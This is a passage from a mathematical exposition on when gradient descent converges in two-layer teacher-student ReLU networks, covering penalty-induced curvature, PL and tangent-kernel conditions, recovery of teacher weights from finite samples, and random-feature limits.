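| Mass outside the discs | ∫ Q dν over the outside | about 2 ∫ Q² dν or more | at least about twice the smallest value of Q there |

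Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the last two conditions of the assumption failed, the second or third ratio could be zero.

The expansion leaves out terms of order Δτ + Δ^(3/2)/τ⁶, where Δ is the excess objective. The proof first chooses τ small enough to control the first of these, and then restricts Δ to control the second. The result is that there are a level J_0 > J\* and a constant μ > 0 such that

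½ ‖∇J‖² ≥ μ (J(ν) − J\*) whenever J(ν) ≤ J_0.

From such a start, gradient flow and gradient descent with small enough steps therefore converge exponentially.

The argument does not depend on the number of neurons, so the same μ and J_0 apply to ten student neurons, a million, or a continuous measure. The starting condition restricts only the value of the objective, whereas the equal-width theorems require each student neuron to start near its own teacher neuron.

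However, the guaranteed region may be tiny. If τ = 0.1 and we ignore constants, the error term Δ^(3/2)/τ⁶ is smaller than Δ only when Δ < 10^-12. Chizat's bound on μ is also pessimistic because it contains a factor of τ⁴.

The penalty does not isolate the minima, because mass can still move between students at the same ω_i. Pieces of the set of minima also still cross where a student has zero mass.

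The theorem of Rebjock and Boumal, which would rule out the PL condition at such a crossing, does not apply here because it requires the function to have two continuous derivatives. A small student with mass ‖w‖² contributes approximately ‖w‖² Q(w/‖w‖), and the second derivatives of this contribution at w = 0 depend on the direction of approach.

### The limit of a small penalty

At λ = 0, a student that reproduces the teacher has no error, so Q is zero everywhere and every H_i is zero. K still penalises errors in the cluster means, but the loss has no second-order penalty on the spread around those means.

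Chizat used earlier results on sparse deconvolution to show that, as λ → 0, Q and the H_i are proportional to λ to leading order, while K tends to a fixed matrix. If the limits of Q/λ and H_i/λ are non-degenerate, the convergence rate is of order λ whenever a cluster has some spread or some mass lies far from every ω_i.

One can check this by hand for a single ReLU teacher neuron v of length 1 with Gaussian inputs and λ < ½. The closed form for a pair of neurons shows that the minimum is a single student (1 − 2λ)v, and at an angle θ from v

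Q = λ (1 − (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π) ≈ λθ²/2,

so the local curvature is exactly λ in every direction. The plain loss, meaning the population loss without the penalty, equals λ² at this minimum.

| λ | Length of the student at the minimum | Plain loss there | Time for a small tilt to shrink tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 10^-2 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 10^-4 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 10^-6 | 2,300 |

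A smaller penalty therefore gives a more accurate minimum but slower convergence to it.

The exponential phase also starts later. If two students of equal mass tilt by an angle θ to opposite sides of v, then for small λ and θ the excess objective is about λθ²/2 + θ³/(6π), and gradient flow reduces the tilt according to

dθ/dt ≈ −λθ − θ²/(2π).

The penalty dominates only once θ is below 2πλ. By then the tilt adds an amount of order λ³ to the plain loss, which for small λ is less than the order λ² added by the penalty itself. With a fixed λ, the penalty gives fast convergence to the regularised minimum, but in this example it barely shortens the time to reach a given plain loss.

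Reducing λ during training avoids this trade-off. A moderate penalty first collapses each cluster to almost a single direction. Since students with the same direction stay together, the network then behaves almost like one with as many neurons as the teacher. If the penalty is then switched off, the cluster means move quickly to the teacher neurons, because their motion depends only on K.

### Conditions that are hard to meet

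The conditions on Q and the H_i concern the regularised minimum, which is unknown before training. Chizat notes that they are known to hold in some deconvolution problems, but that it is unclear how to verify them in advance for neural networks.

The theorem also requires features to have a second derivative that does not change abruptly. ReLU features have no second derivative. Turning a ReLU neuron by a small angle θ switches it on or off for a fraction θ/π of the inputs, so the root-mean-square change in its derivative is of order √θ. For a second derivative to exist, that change would have to be of order θ.

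Chizat also proved a global theorem for training that starts from students spread over the whole sphere. In the first phase of training, the directions change much more slowly than the masses. The objective is convex in the masses, so mass builds up on the students that point close to some ω_i. Once J falls below J_0, the local theorem applies.

For this to work, the initial student neurons must cover the sphere finely enough, with gaps at most proportional to J_0 − J\*. The gaps between m random directions shrink only like m^(-1/(d−1)), up to logarithms. Halving them takes 2^(d−1) times as many neurons, which is about 500,000 times as many for d = 20. Chizat argues that this exponential dependence is unavoidable under such general assumptions, because they include the minimisation of any smooth function on the sphere, and only dense sampling can ensure that some starting point lies in the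 basin of a global minimum.

### Experiments on deconvolution and a small network

Chizat tested the local picture on two noiseless problems. The first was deconvolution, which recovers the positions and heights of a few spikes from a blurred signal. The spikes correspond to the teacher neurons, and the features are smooth. Training started close to the minimiser.

With three spikes and three particles, convergence was exponential and fast, as expected when clusters have no spread. Adding one particle made it much slower, and 20 particles behaved much like four. This matches the expansion, in which one extra particle is enough to introduce spread. Convergence was exponential for every positive λ that Chizat tried, and faster for larger λ.

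The second problem used a two-layer network with 20 input weights per neuron (d + 1 = 20 in Chizat's notation), a teacher with five neurons and inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere. Each neuron computed ReLU(Σ_j x_j w_j|w_j|). This is an ordinary ReLU neuron whose jth weight is w_j|w_j|, so the penalty ‖w‖² is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This parametrisation makes the feature differentiable on the sphere, but the feature still lacks the second derivative that the theorem requires. The experiment therefore tests whether the predicted behaviour also occurs outside the theorem's assumptions.

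From random starts, stochastic gradient descent again converged exponentially for positive λ, and faster for larger λ. But a student with five neurons converged much as wider ones did. Chizat takes this as a sign that errors in the cluster means dominated, so this experiment provides little evidence about the spread term.

Chizat also varied the number of neurons and the speed of directions relative to masses, with five random runs per setting. Training succeeded more often with more neurons, even beyond the teacher's five, and needed far fewer than the global theorem requires. The relative speed affected how fast training converged but had no clear effect on whether it succeeded, so the theorem's condition that directions move slowly may be needed only for the proof.

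### ReLU teachers with finitely many samples

*On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* extends Chizat's method to ReLU by working with the empirical loss. The teacher neurons are orthogonal with positive output weights, the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the labels contain no noise. The penalty is λ Σ_j |a_j|‖w_j‖.

The first theorem removes the assumption of a sparse minimiser. If the number of samples N exceeds some polynomial in k and d, and λ is small enough, then with high probability the regularised empirical loss has a unique minimiser with exactly k neurons. The squared errors in the neurons' sizes sum to at most order kλ², as do those in their directions. The proof also shows that Q is zero only at these k directions.

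A short calculation shows why this setting needs no separate assumption about H_i. If no sample lies on the hyperplane of neuron i, then the same samples activate every neuron that points close enough to ω_i. Each sample's contribution to Q is then linear in ω, so Q(ω) = c·ω + λ near ω_i, for some fixed vector c. Since Q and its gradient along the sphere vanish at ω_i, c must equal −λω_i. So at an angle θ from ω_i,

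Q = λ(1 − cos θ),

and the local curvature is again exactly λ. As a result, the paper only has to assume that the outputs of the k neurons are linearly independent on the samples, which is weaker than assuming that K is positive definite.

This works only between the kinks, which lie where the samples' hyperplanes cut the sphere of directions. More samples bring the kinks closer together. The paper estimates that the smooth region around each ω_i has size of order 1/(Nk), and takes λ of order 1/(Nk^(3/2)). More data therefore shrinks the region where the guarantee holds and lowers the curvature there. The paper describes these estimates as conservative.

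Under these assumptions, gradient descent with a special step size converges exponentially after an initial exploration phase. The step-size constant α must be below λ²/(8C²), where C bounds the objective during training, and the student needs at least a constant times exp(1/α²)/α neurons. For λ = 0.1 and C = 1, exp(1/α²) exceeds e^640,000.

In simulations, far fewer neurons were enough. With d = k = 5 and 100 samples, a student with 100 neurons learned the teacher well, while a student with five did not reach the global minimum. In a two-dimensional example with two teacher neurons and 15 student neurons, the student neurons that started near a teacher direction moved towards it and the distant ones vanished. Replacing the penalty with ordinary weight decay gave almost the same loss curves.

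### A curvature condition proved from the teacher

Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, derived the required curvature from the teacher instead of assuming it, for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs and the population loss. Their output weights can have either sign, and they train both layers with weight decay. The teacher must satisfy three conditions:

- Its weight vectors v_i span a subspace of much lower dimension than d.
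- Any two of them are at an angle of at least Δ, ignoring signs.
- The matrix Σ_i a_i v_i v_iᵀ, where a_i is the output weight of teacher neuron i, has full rank in this subspace.

The third condition lets a single gradient step find the subspace at the start of training.

The curvature comes from a dual certificate, a function η on the sphere of the form η(ω) = E[q(x) σ(ω·x)] for some function q. (Here σ is ReLU without its constant and linear parts, which Zhou and Ge fit separately.) It equals the sign of a_i at each teacher direction v_i, and at an angle δ from the nearest teacher direction it satisfies

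|η(ω)| ≤ 1 − ρδ², with ρ > 0.

This is closely related to Chizat's optimality function. For small λ, the error at the regularised minimum is about −λq(x) for a suitable q, so, for positive output weights, Q is about λ(1 − η). The bound on η then keeps Q/λ positive away from the teacher directions and gives it positive curvature at those directions.

The certificate η lets us bound the spread when the objective is small. We take the weights to be positive for simplicity. The integral of η over the student is at most the student's total mass minus ρ Σ_j (mass of student j) · δ_j². The integral over the teacher equals the teacher's total mass. The two integrals differ by at most a constant times the root-mean-square error of the student's output.

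At the regularised minimum, the student has no more mass than the teacher, and its error is of order λ. The sum Σ_j (mass of student j) · δ_j² is therefore at most of order λ. More generally, Zhou and Ge proved that if the excess objective is ζ, this sum is at most of order ζ/λ.

This leads to a lower bound on the gradient,

‖∇J‖² ≥ c ζ⁴/λ², for ζ between about λ² and λ^(9/5),

where c depends only on the teacher. At fixed λ, the gradient norm is thus at least proportional to ζ². The gradient exponent is a = 2, so the bound is much weaker than the PL condition. It also covers only a narrow range: at λ = 0.001 the upper end is about four times the lower end, ignoring constants. Below λ² it gives no rate at all.

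To reach smaller losses, Zhou and Ge halve λ whenever the excess has fallen to the lower end of the range. This moves the range down, and training continues. After order log(1/ε) such rounds, the plain loss is at most ε. The number of gradient steps is polynomial in 1/ε, so convergence is slower than in Chizat's theorem. However, the students end up at the teacher's weights, without the error that a fixed penalty leaves.

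This last stage works for any student with at least as many neurons as the teacher, provided the excess is small at the start. Reaching it requires a number of neurons that is exponential in the dimension of the teacher's subspace, but that depends on d only through logarithms and does not depend on the final accuracy. The training procedure also includes a convex fit of the output weights, because Zhou and Ge could not analyse joint training of both layers between the early and final stages.

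### Curvature from the training error

Without a penalty, Q still has curvature while the student's output is wrong. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, build on this. Their students have unit length and equal output weights 1/m, the activation is smooth, and there is no regularisation. They assume that for every student within some fixed distance of a teacher neuron, the curvature of Q_ν along the sphere is at least

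C · (E[(f_ν(x) − teacher(x))²])^(1/2)

throughout training. The root-mean-square error thus takes the place of λ, and the guaranteed curvature vanishes as the loss does. They point out that curvature independent of the loss would need a strongly convex regulariser, and that even their weaker condition can hold only for teachers with finitely many neurons.

They use this curvature to show that a finite network stays close to its infinite-width limit. Near a teacher neuron, the curvature damps small differences between the two networks. Together with conditions on stability and symmetry, this lets a network with polynomially many neurons in d follow the infinite-width network until it has learned the teacher.

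Suppose the teacher is a single neuron whose activation is an even polynomial, and the polynomial's Hermite expansion (which suits Gaussian inputs) has no terms below degree 4. The theorem then requires at least d^52 neurons and d^44 samples. In the simulations, the squared gap between the two outputs fell at least as fast as 1/m once m was large enough, even where the assumptions failed.

When the curvature is proportional to the error, the loss decays as a power of time rather than exponentially. Suppose the only remaining error is a spread s of the student neurons around the teacher neurons. For a smooth activation, the output error and the curvature are both of order s². The spread therefore obeys ds/dt ≈ −c s³, so s falls like t^(-1/2) and the loss like t^(-2).

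This rate is just too slow for a later theorem in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026), which shows that the finite network stays close to the infinite-width one for all time. The theorem requires the integral of the square root of the infinite-width loss over all time to be finite, but assumes nothing about curvature near the minimum. The integral is finite if the loss falls faster than t^-2, and diverges logarithmically at exactly t^-2.

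Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) proved local convergence at a polynomial rate for an infinitely wide ReLU student without a penalty, in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*. They explain the slow rate with a simpler model, in which a measure on a torus evolves towards a uniform target. In this model, a perturbation of frequency n decays at a rate proportional to n^(2−2s), where s describes the smoothness of the kernel.

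For ReLU with d inputs, the corresponding value of s makes this rate n^(-d), so fine ripples decay very slowly and no single exponential rate covers them all. The theorem assumes a smooth target measure, which excludes every teacher with finitely many neurons.

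## Finite data and wide networks: when a positive tangent kernel gives the PL condition

With finitely many samples, the PL condition can hold for a student with extra neurons even without a penalty. It holds if small changes to the weights can adjust the student's output at each sample independently of the others. This is possible near a random starting point if the student is very wide, but not at the teacher's weights once there are more than kd samples.

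### The tangent-kernel inequality

Let r be the list of the N errors student(x_i) − teacher(x_i), so that the empirical loss is L̂ = ‖r‖²/(2N). Let J be the Jacobian, whose ith row is the gradient of student(x_i) with respect to all md weights. By the chain rule ∇L̂ = Jᵀr/N, and therefore

‖∇L̂‖² = r·Θr/N², where Θ = JJᵀ.

The N × N matrix Θ is the tangent kernel, whose entries are the inner products of the output's gradients at pairs of samples. For the ReLU sum, the gradient with respect to w_j is x if neuron j is active at x and zero otherwise, so the entry for samples x_i and x_l is x_i·x_l times the number of student neurons active at both.

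If μ is the smallest eigenvalue of Θ/N, then r·Θr ≥ μN‖r‖², which gives

½ ‖∇L̂‖² ≥ μ L̂.

This is the PL condition, and it holds for any labels. Liu and colleagues sum the loss over the samples instead of averaging it, so their constants are N times the ones here.

The kernel can be positive even where the loss is not convex. Take one sample with label 1 and a model with two weights whose output is w_1w_2. The loss is ½(w_1w_2 − 1)², and the kernel is the number w_1² + w_2². The exact fits form the hyperbola w_1w_2 = 1, on which the kernel is at least 2, so the PL condition holds near every exact fit. But the determinant of the Hessian is (1 − p)(3p − 1) with p = w_1w_2, which is negative when p > 1, so the loss is not convex in any neighborhood of an exact fit.

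At zero loss, the Hessian is JᵀJ/N, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Θ/N but is md × md, while the kernel Θ is N × N. Θ is therefore always singular when there are more samples than weights, and the Hessian at zero loss is always singular when there are fewer.

The PL condition can hold even when the kernel Θ is singular. Liu and colleagues proved only that some choice of labels then breaks it, because the error can lie in a direction that Θ maps to zero, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is positive. The teacher's labels need not have this effect. With equal widths and N > kd, Θ is singular everywhere, yet the PL condition holds near the teacher when the empirical Hessian is positive definite there. This is because the error close to the teacher is approximately J times the displacement of the weights, and Θ does not map such errors to zero.

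### Very wide networks near their starting point

Liu and colleagues proved that the kernel stays positive definite around a random starting point if the network is wide enough. Their theorem covers networks of any depth, but two layers are enough to show the mechanism. With two layers, the student is (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x), training changes both layers, and all weights start as independent Gaussian draws.

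Each of the m neurons contributes a gradient of size about 1/√m, so to leading order neither the squared length of the whole gradient nor the kernel depends on the width. For infinitely wide networks, the kernel is positive definite unless the training inputs are degenerate, and at large finite width it is close to that limit with high probability.

The second derivatives, however, do not couple different neurons, so the Hessian of the output is block diagonal, with each block of norm about 1/√m. Its largest eigenvalue is therefore also of order 1/√m. If the weights move by a fixed distance R, the change in the gradients shrinks as m grows, and so does the change in the kernel.

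As long as the PL condition holds, gradient flow from an initial loss L̂_0 travels at most √(2L̂_0/μ), by the path-length bound for a = 1/2. If the condition holds in a ball around the starting point whose radius is larger than this bound, the flow stays in the ball and its loss falls exponentially to zero, so the ball contains an exact fit. Liu and colleagues prove this for gradient descent with a somewhat larger radius, and give a version for stochastic gradient descent.

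The width this requires is large. Let μ_0 be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at the start and μ < μ_0 the constant that should survive, both for the summed loss. For one hidden layer, the theorem needs a width of order

N/(μ⁸(μ_0 − μ)²),

up to logarithms and with the other quantities fixed. The best choice is μ = 0.8μ_0, which makes the width proportional to N/μ_0¹⁰. Halving the initial eigenvalue then multiplies the required width by 1,024.

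The loss is still not convex near the exact fits. Its Hessian is the Gram part, which has rank at most N, plus the second derivatives of the outputs weighted by the errors. The errors can have either sign, so the second part can add negative curvature in directions where the Gram part has none. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is non-convex near the fits when the second-derivative matrix of some output has rank above 2N, which is typical of two-layer networks with more than 2N neurons. The negative curvature is weak, at most of order 1/√m times the size of the errors.

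The theorem assumes twice-differentiable activations. Liu and colleagues expect it to hold for ReLU too but do not prove this. Unlike the networks in the theorem, the plain ReLU sum also has fixed positive output weights and no 1/√m factor, so its output at random initialization grows in proportion to m.

### Why the kernel is singular at the teacher's weights

The population loss violates the PL condition near aligned minima when the student has extra neurons. The theorem about wide networks does not contradict this, because it concerns other points in weight space and finitely many samples.

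At an aligned minimum without zero neurons, student neurons that share a teacher neuron contribute the same d columns to J, so J has rank at most kd, however wide the student network is. With N > kd samples, at least N − kd eigenvalues of the kernel Θ are zero. With fewer than kd samples, Θ can be positive definite there, but then even a student network as wide as the teacher has a continuum of exact fits around the teacher's weights. So, apart from the borderline case N = kd, Θ is positive definite at the teacher's weights only when there are too few samples to determine them.

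Moving slightly away from the minimum does little to raise the rank of J. We assign each student neuron to a teacher neuron. At samples where every student neuron is active exactly when its teacher neuron is, the rows of J are the same as at an aligned minimum, so their rank is at most kd. Each remaining sample adds at most 1 to the rank. A positive definite kernel therefore requires at least N − kd samples at which some student neuron is active and its teacher neuron is not, or the reverse.

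Take a teacher with k = 10 neurons, d = 100 inputs and N = 5,000 samples:

| Student | Weights | Rank of J | Zero eigenvalues of Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons, any weights | 1,000 | at most 1,000 | at least 4,000 |
| 11 neurons, any weights | 1,100 | at most 1,100 | at least 3,900 |
| 1,000 neurons, aligned minimum | 100,000 | at most 1,000 | at least 4,000 |
| 1,000 neurons, random directions | 100,000 | typically 5,000 | typically none |

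The kernel can be positive definite only if the student has at least N/d = 50 neurons. Even with 1,000 neurons, some student neuron must differ from its teacher at 4,000 or more of the 5,000 samples. The exact fits that the kernel argument covers are therefore not aligned.

For ReLU, the PL condition holds in a tiny ball around an aligned minimum if no sample lies exactly on a teacher hyperplane, even though the kernel is singular there. Small enough changes to the weights then switch no neuron on or off at any sample, so the student's outputs are linear in the weights and the empirical loss is exactly quadratic. The PL constant μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of JᵀJ/N, which is at least about 0.091 for an orthonormal teacher and many samples, as with equal widths.

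But the ball shrinks as N grows. In the example, the sample closest to any of the ten hyperplanes is typically about 2.5 millionths of a radian from it, so a tilt of that size in the worst direction leaves the quadratic region. Within this region, opposite tilts of two students that share a teacher neuron leave the empirical loss unchanged but raise the population loss, because some inputs outside the sample fall between the two hyperplanes.

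The kernel argument also fails as the number of samples N grows without limit. The eigenvalues of Θ/N add up to the average squared length of the gradient of the output. For the ReLU sum this is about md/2, since roughly half the neurons are active at a typical input and ‖x‖² averages d. The smallest of the N eigenvalues is at most their average, which is about md/(2N). With 1,000 student neurons and input dimension 100, this bound is 10 for N = 5,000 and 0.5 for N = 100,000. Above 100,000 there are more samples than weights, so the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero.

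An infinitely wide student with normalised outputs has enough weights for any N, but the eigenvalues of its tangent kernel still have a finite sum, so they accumulate at zero and no positive PL constant holds for every N. The ratio of ½‖∇L̂‖² to L̂ is r·Θr/(N‖r‖²), an average of the eigenvalues weighted by how much of the error r lies along each eigenvector. When two student neurons tilt to opposite sides of a teacher neuron, the error is confined to a thin wedge of inputs and lies almost entirely along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

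### How many samples separate the teacher from other exact fits

The kernel inequality shows that training can reach some exact fit. Whether a student near the teacher ends up computing the teacher's function depends on which other exact fits lie nearby. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023) answered this question for smooth activations, in terms of the number of samples, in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*.

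The student is Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x), with both layers trained, which gives (d + 1)m parameters. The teacher has the same form, with k distinct nonzero weight vectors and nonzero output weights. The activation must equal its power series near zero, and the series must have a nonzero constant term, infinitely many nonzero coefficients of even degree and infinitely many of odd degree. These conditions are exactly what makes the functions σ(w_1·x), …, σ(w_r·x) linearly independent for any distinct vectors w_1, …, w_r. The exponential function meets them, as does almost any horizontal shift of sigmoid or tanh, though unshifted sigmoid and tanh do not. ReLU fails because it is not analytic, and because a neuron with weights 2v computes twice the function of one with weights v.

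Luo and colleagues call a global minimum of the empirical loss perfect if the student equals the teacher at every input, and imperfect if it only fits the samples. By linear independence, every teacher vector must appear among the student's vectors at a perfect minimum, and the output weights of the student neurons with that vector must add up to the teacher's output weight. Other vectors may also appear, provided that the output weights at each one add up to zero.

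The perfect minima thus split into branches according to which students share a vector. A branch with r distinct vectors is a flat piece of dimension

(m − r) + (r − k)d.

The first term counts the ways to shift output weight between students at the same vector, and the second counts the free positions of the r − k vectors that do not belong to the teacher.

Each sample imposes one equation on the (d + 1)m parameters, so N samples typically leave a set of exact fits of dimension (d + 1)m − N. Once this number has fallen to the dimension of a branch, there is no room for imperfect minima around a typical point of the branch. This happens at

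N = r + (m + k − r)d.

From then on, for almost every choice of samples, almost every point of the branch has a neighbourhood in which all exact fits are perfect. Luo and colleagues call such a point recovery stable: gradient flow from any nearby start converges to a student that computes the teacher's function. The more distinct vectors a branch has, the fewer samples it needs. For k = 10 and d = 100, the thresholds are:

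| Perfect minima | Samples needed | m = 11 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All m student vectors distinct | m + kd | 1,011 | 2,000 |
| Every student at a teacher vector | k + md | 1,110 | 100,010 |
| Every point of every branch | more than (d + 1)m | 1,112 | 101,001 |

With up to (d + 1)k = 1,010 samples, no perfect minimum is recovery stable at either width. With 1,000 student neurons and 5,000 samples, only branches with at least 970 distinct vectors have separated.

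In the paper's smallest example, the teacher has one neuron and the student has two. There are two inputs, so the student has six parameters. If one student neuron copies the teacher's and the other has a different weight vector and zero output weight, four samples are enough. If both student neurons have the teacher's weight vector and split its output weight, five are needed.

The rate of convergence also depends on the branch. After separation, the loss has the Morse–Bott property at almost every point of a branch exactly when two things hold:

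- Each teacher vector has a single student.
- Every extra student is either alone at its vector with output weight zero or shares the vector with one other student that cancels it.

Gradient flow that converges to such a point does so exponentially, though the formal theorem on rates requires slightly more samples, m + (m + k − r)d. Extra neurons are therefore harmless if they stay away from the teacher's vectors. The property fails if two students share a teacher vector, as in the ReLU problem, but here cancelling moves raise the loss as the fourth power of the distance instead of the cube.

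For these branches, Luo and colleagues bound the loss at time t by a constant times (distance to the limit)⁴ + e^(-bt) for some b > 0. The bound does not give the rate at which the distance shrinks. If the loss is proportional to the fourth power of the distance, the loss falls like t^-2.

With at most (d + 1)k samples, the loss has the Morse–Bott property around every perfect minimum, and gradient flow started nearby always converges exponentially. The tangent kernel can be positive definite at the teacher's weights only in this range. But imperfect minima then surround the perfect ones, so a small perturbation can lead to a student that fits the samples but differs from the teacher elsewhere.

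The thresholds do not carry over to the ReLU sum. Near an aligned ReLU minimum where students share a teacher neuron, these students can always tilt in opposite directions without crossing any sample if the tilts are small enough, so imperfect minima lie arbitrarily close for every finite N. However, these minima barely raise the population loss. Two students of length ½ can typically tilt in a given direction by about 0.8/N each before crossing a sample, which adds only about 10^-12 to the population loss when N = 5,000.

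Luo and colleagues do not estimate the size of the neighbourhoods or the constants in the rates. Their results also assume initial weights near a perfect minimum, whereas the theorem for wide networks assumes random ones.

### What a nearly constant kernel cannot learn

A wide student trained near a random starting point fits the samples, but it may not learn the teacher. While the weights stay close to their initial values, few neurons switch on or off at any given input, so the change in a ReLU student's output is approximately

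Σ_j 1[w_j(0)·x > 0] (w_j − w_j(0))·x,

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a linear combination of md fixed functions of x, chosen at random before training. Training only adjusts the coefficients.

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that such a model cannot efficiently represent even one ReLU neuron with a bias, ReLU(v·x + b), on Gaussian inputs. Suppose v has length d³ and b is chosen suitably. If a combination of R random functions with coefficients of size at most C approximates the neuron with mean squared error at most 1/50, then RC ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴) for a constant c > 0.

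The proof uses a zigzag function ψ of one variable, which resembles a sine wave and is a sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons and a constant. If v has a random direction and length d, the squared correlation between ψ(v·x) and any function f fixed in advance is on average at most 20e^(-cd) times the mean square of f. A combination of R such functions therefore has a correlation with ψ(v·x) of at most RC times an exponentially small number, so approximating ψ(v·x) requires an exponentially large RC. If every ReLU neuron in the zigzag could be approximated with a small RC, their sum could be too, so at least one of the neurons must require an exponentially large RC.

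The theorem has two versions. If each random function first applies a random linear map to x, as the neurons of a random network do, then every direction of v is hard. For functions drawn from any other fixed distribution, some v is hard. The second version covers kernel methods and the functions 1[w_j(0)·x > 0]x_a that arise in training the first layer.

A single-neuron student trained by gradient descent can learn a single neuron without a bias, because the student's weight vector can turn all the way to the teacher's. Safran and colleagues conclude that, even for k = 1, the tangent-kernel approach cannot explain learning in their teacher-student problem unless the student's width is exponential in d.

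This conclusion is too strong at moderate accuracy, because their teacher neurons have weight vectors of length 1 and no bias. For such a neuron, the average of ReLU(v·x)² is ½. When the function is expanded in orthogonal polynomials, the constant term contributes 0.159 of this average, the linear term 0.250 and the quadratic term 0.080. The best quadratic polynomial therefore has a mean squared error of only 0.011, which is below 1/50. With 100 inputs, the polynomials of degree at most 2 form a space of dimension 5,151, which is far from exponential in d.

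The dimension needed grows quickly with the accuracy required. Polynomials of degree at most 4 form a space of dimension 4.6 million but lower the error only to about 0.005. Yehudai and Shamir also describe a trade-off between the neuron's length and the required accuracy. For a neuron of length 1, this gives an exponential lower bound once the root-mean-square error must be below about 1/(50d³), again for a suitable bias.

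The bound is on the product RC, so it does not exclude a moderate number of random functions with very large coefficients. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the number of functions alone must be exponential. The bound also does not apply to training in which the kernel changes substantially. Liu and colleagues point out that exponential convergence requires only that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stay positive, not that the kernel stay nearly constant. But with N > kd samples, the smallest eigenvalue is zero at an aligned minimum, so this condition also fails for a student that approaches one.

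## A weaker gradient inequality that survives extra neurons

With extra student neurons and no penalty, the PL condition fails for the population loss, but a weaker lower bound on the gradient still holds. Zhou and colleagues proved that once the loss is small enough, the gradient norm is at least a constant times the loss. This is the general gradient inequality with exponent a = 1 instead of 1/2. The constant does not depend on how many extra neurons the student has.

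### The network and the reasons for its form

Their teacher and student compute

teacher(x) = |v_1·x| + … + |v_k·x|

student(x) = ‖w_1‖ |w_1·x| + … + ‖w_m‖ |w_m·x|, with m ≥ k,

on Gaussian inputs. Any two teacher neurons are at an angle of at least Δ, ignoring signs, and their lengths lie between two positive bounds. The formulas below take every teacher neuron to have length 1.

The absolute value avoids the reversed-teacher problem of ReLU, because v and −v are then the same neuron.

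The factor ‖w_j‖ smooths the loss near zero. The gradient with respect to w_j is

‖w_j‖ (I + ŵ_jŵ_jᵀ) E[r(x) sign(w_j·x) x], where ŵ_j = w_j/‖w_j‖,

and it tends to zero as the neuron shrinks, whatever its direction. The factor also keeps all output weights nonnegative. If they could have either sign, a student could contain the terms +|w·x| and −|w·x| for an arbitrary w. These cancel at every input, so nothing would push either neuron towards a teacher.

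This choice of output weight also helps to explain why the results don't depend on the student's width. Replacing a neuron w with two copies of w/√2 changes neither the output nor the norm of the whole gradient. In the plain ReLU sum, splitting a neuron w into two copies of w/2 doubles its contribution to the squared gradient norm.

### Reducing a ReLU teacher to this case

Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, a ReLU teacher is the sum of a linear function and half an absolute-value network. For Gaussian inputs, the best linear fit to the teacher's output is ½(v_1 + … + v_k)·x. Subtracting it from the labels leaves ½(|v_1·x| + … + |v_k·x|). The same holds for any input distribution that is symmetric about zero and not confined to a proper subspace.

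Alternatively, one can keep the ReLU labels and add a trainable linear term β·x to a ReLU student with output weights ‖w_j‖. When β is optimal for the current student neurons, the loss is a quarter of the absolute-value loss L.

Zhou and colleagues eliminate β in this way, but the inequality also holds if gradient descent trains β together with the neurons. The loss is then ½‖β − β_best‖² + L/4, where β_best depends on the student neurons. The gradient with respect to β is large if β is far from β_best, and if β is close, the gradient with respect to the neurons is almost the same as when β is eliminated. Balancing the two cases gives a = 1 again, with a constant of order 1/k.

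Because the linear term absorbs the difference between v and −v, the student still matches the teacher's directions only up to sign.

### The inequality and the number of steps

Their theorem gives a threshold L_0, polynomial in Δ and 1/k, such that

‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ c L(w) whenever L(w) ≤ L_0,

with c of order 1/√k. Neither L_0 nor c depends on m. The loss therefore has no critical points with values between 0 and L_0, for any number of student neurons.

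To turn this into a statement about gradient descent, one also has to know how far a step can overshoot. For a change U in the weights, the loss exceeds its linear prediction by at most terms of order

k^(1/4) √L ‖U‖^(3/2) + k ‖U‖² + ‖U‖⁴.

An ordinary smoothness bound would have only the quadratic term. The power 3/2 appears because a small step can turn a short neuron through a large angle and change its sign at many inputs. The gradient inequality bounds √L by a multiple of ‖∇L‖^(1/2), so for U = −η∇L the first term is at most of order η^(3/2)‖∇L‖².

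With a step size η of at most order 1/k, each step then lowers the loss by at least ηc²L²/4. So 1/L grows by at least ηc²/4 per step, and the loss falls below a target ε after order k/(ηε) steps. At the largest allowed step size, the number of steps is order k²/ε.

### How the proof works

The proof first shows what a student with small loss must look like, then constructs a direction in which the loss has a large slope.

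**A student neuron near every teacher neuron.** For a teacher neuron v, let the slab be the set of inputs with |v·x| ≤ τ. We define a test function that is zero outside the slab and equals |v·x| minus its slab average inside. The test function's correlation with the neuron |v·x| is of order τ³. A neuron at an angle φ from v is linear on most of the slab, and its correlation with the test function is at most of order τ⁴/φ.

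Now suppose that no student neuron lies within an angle δ of v, and call ‖w_j‖² the mass of student neuron j. At small loss the total mass is of order k, so all the other neurons together can cancel at most order kτ⁴/δ of the correlation. If τ is a small multiple of δ/k, most of the τ³ correlation remains, so the loss is at least of order (δ/k)³. Hence at loss L, each teacher neuron has a student neuron within an angle of order kL^(1/3), and the student neurons within that angle have at least half the teacher neuron's mass. The cube root is the right power, because two student neurons tilted by δ to opposite sides of a teacher neuron have a loss of order δ³.

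**The average neuron.** Assign each student neuron to its nearest teacher neuron and flip its sign, if necessary, so that w_j·v_i ≥ 0. The average neuron of group i is the sum of ‖w_j‖w_j over the group, and g_i is its difference from v_i. The error then splits into r = r_1 + r_2, where

r_1(x) = Σ_i sign(v_i·x) g_i·x

and r_2(x) is the sum of 2‖w_j‖|w_j·x| over the student neurons whose sign at x differs from that of their teacher neuron.

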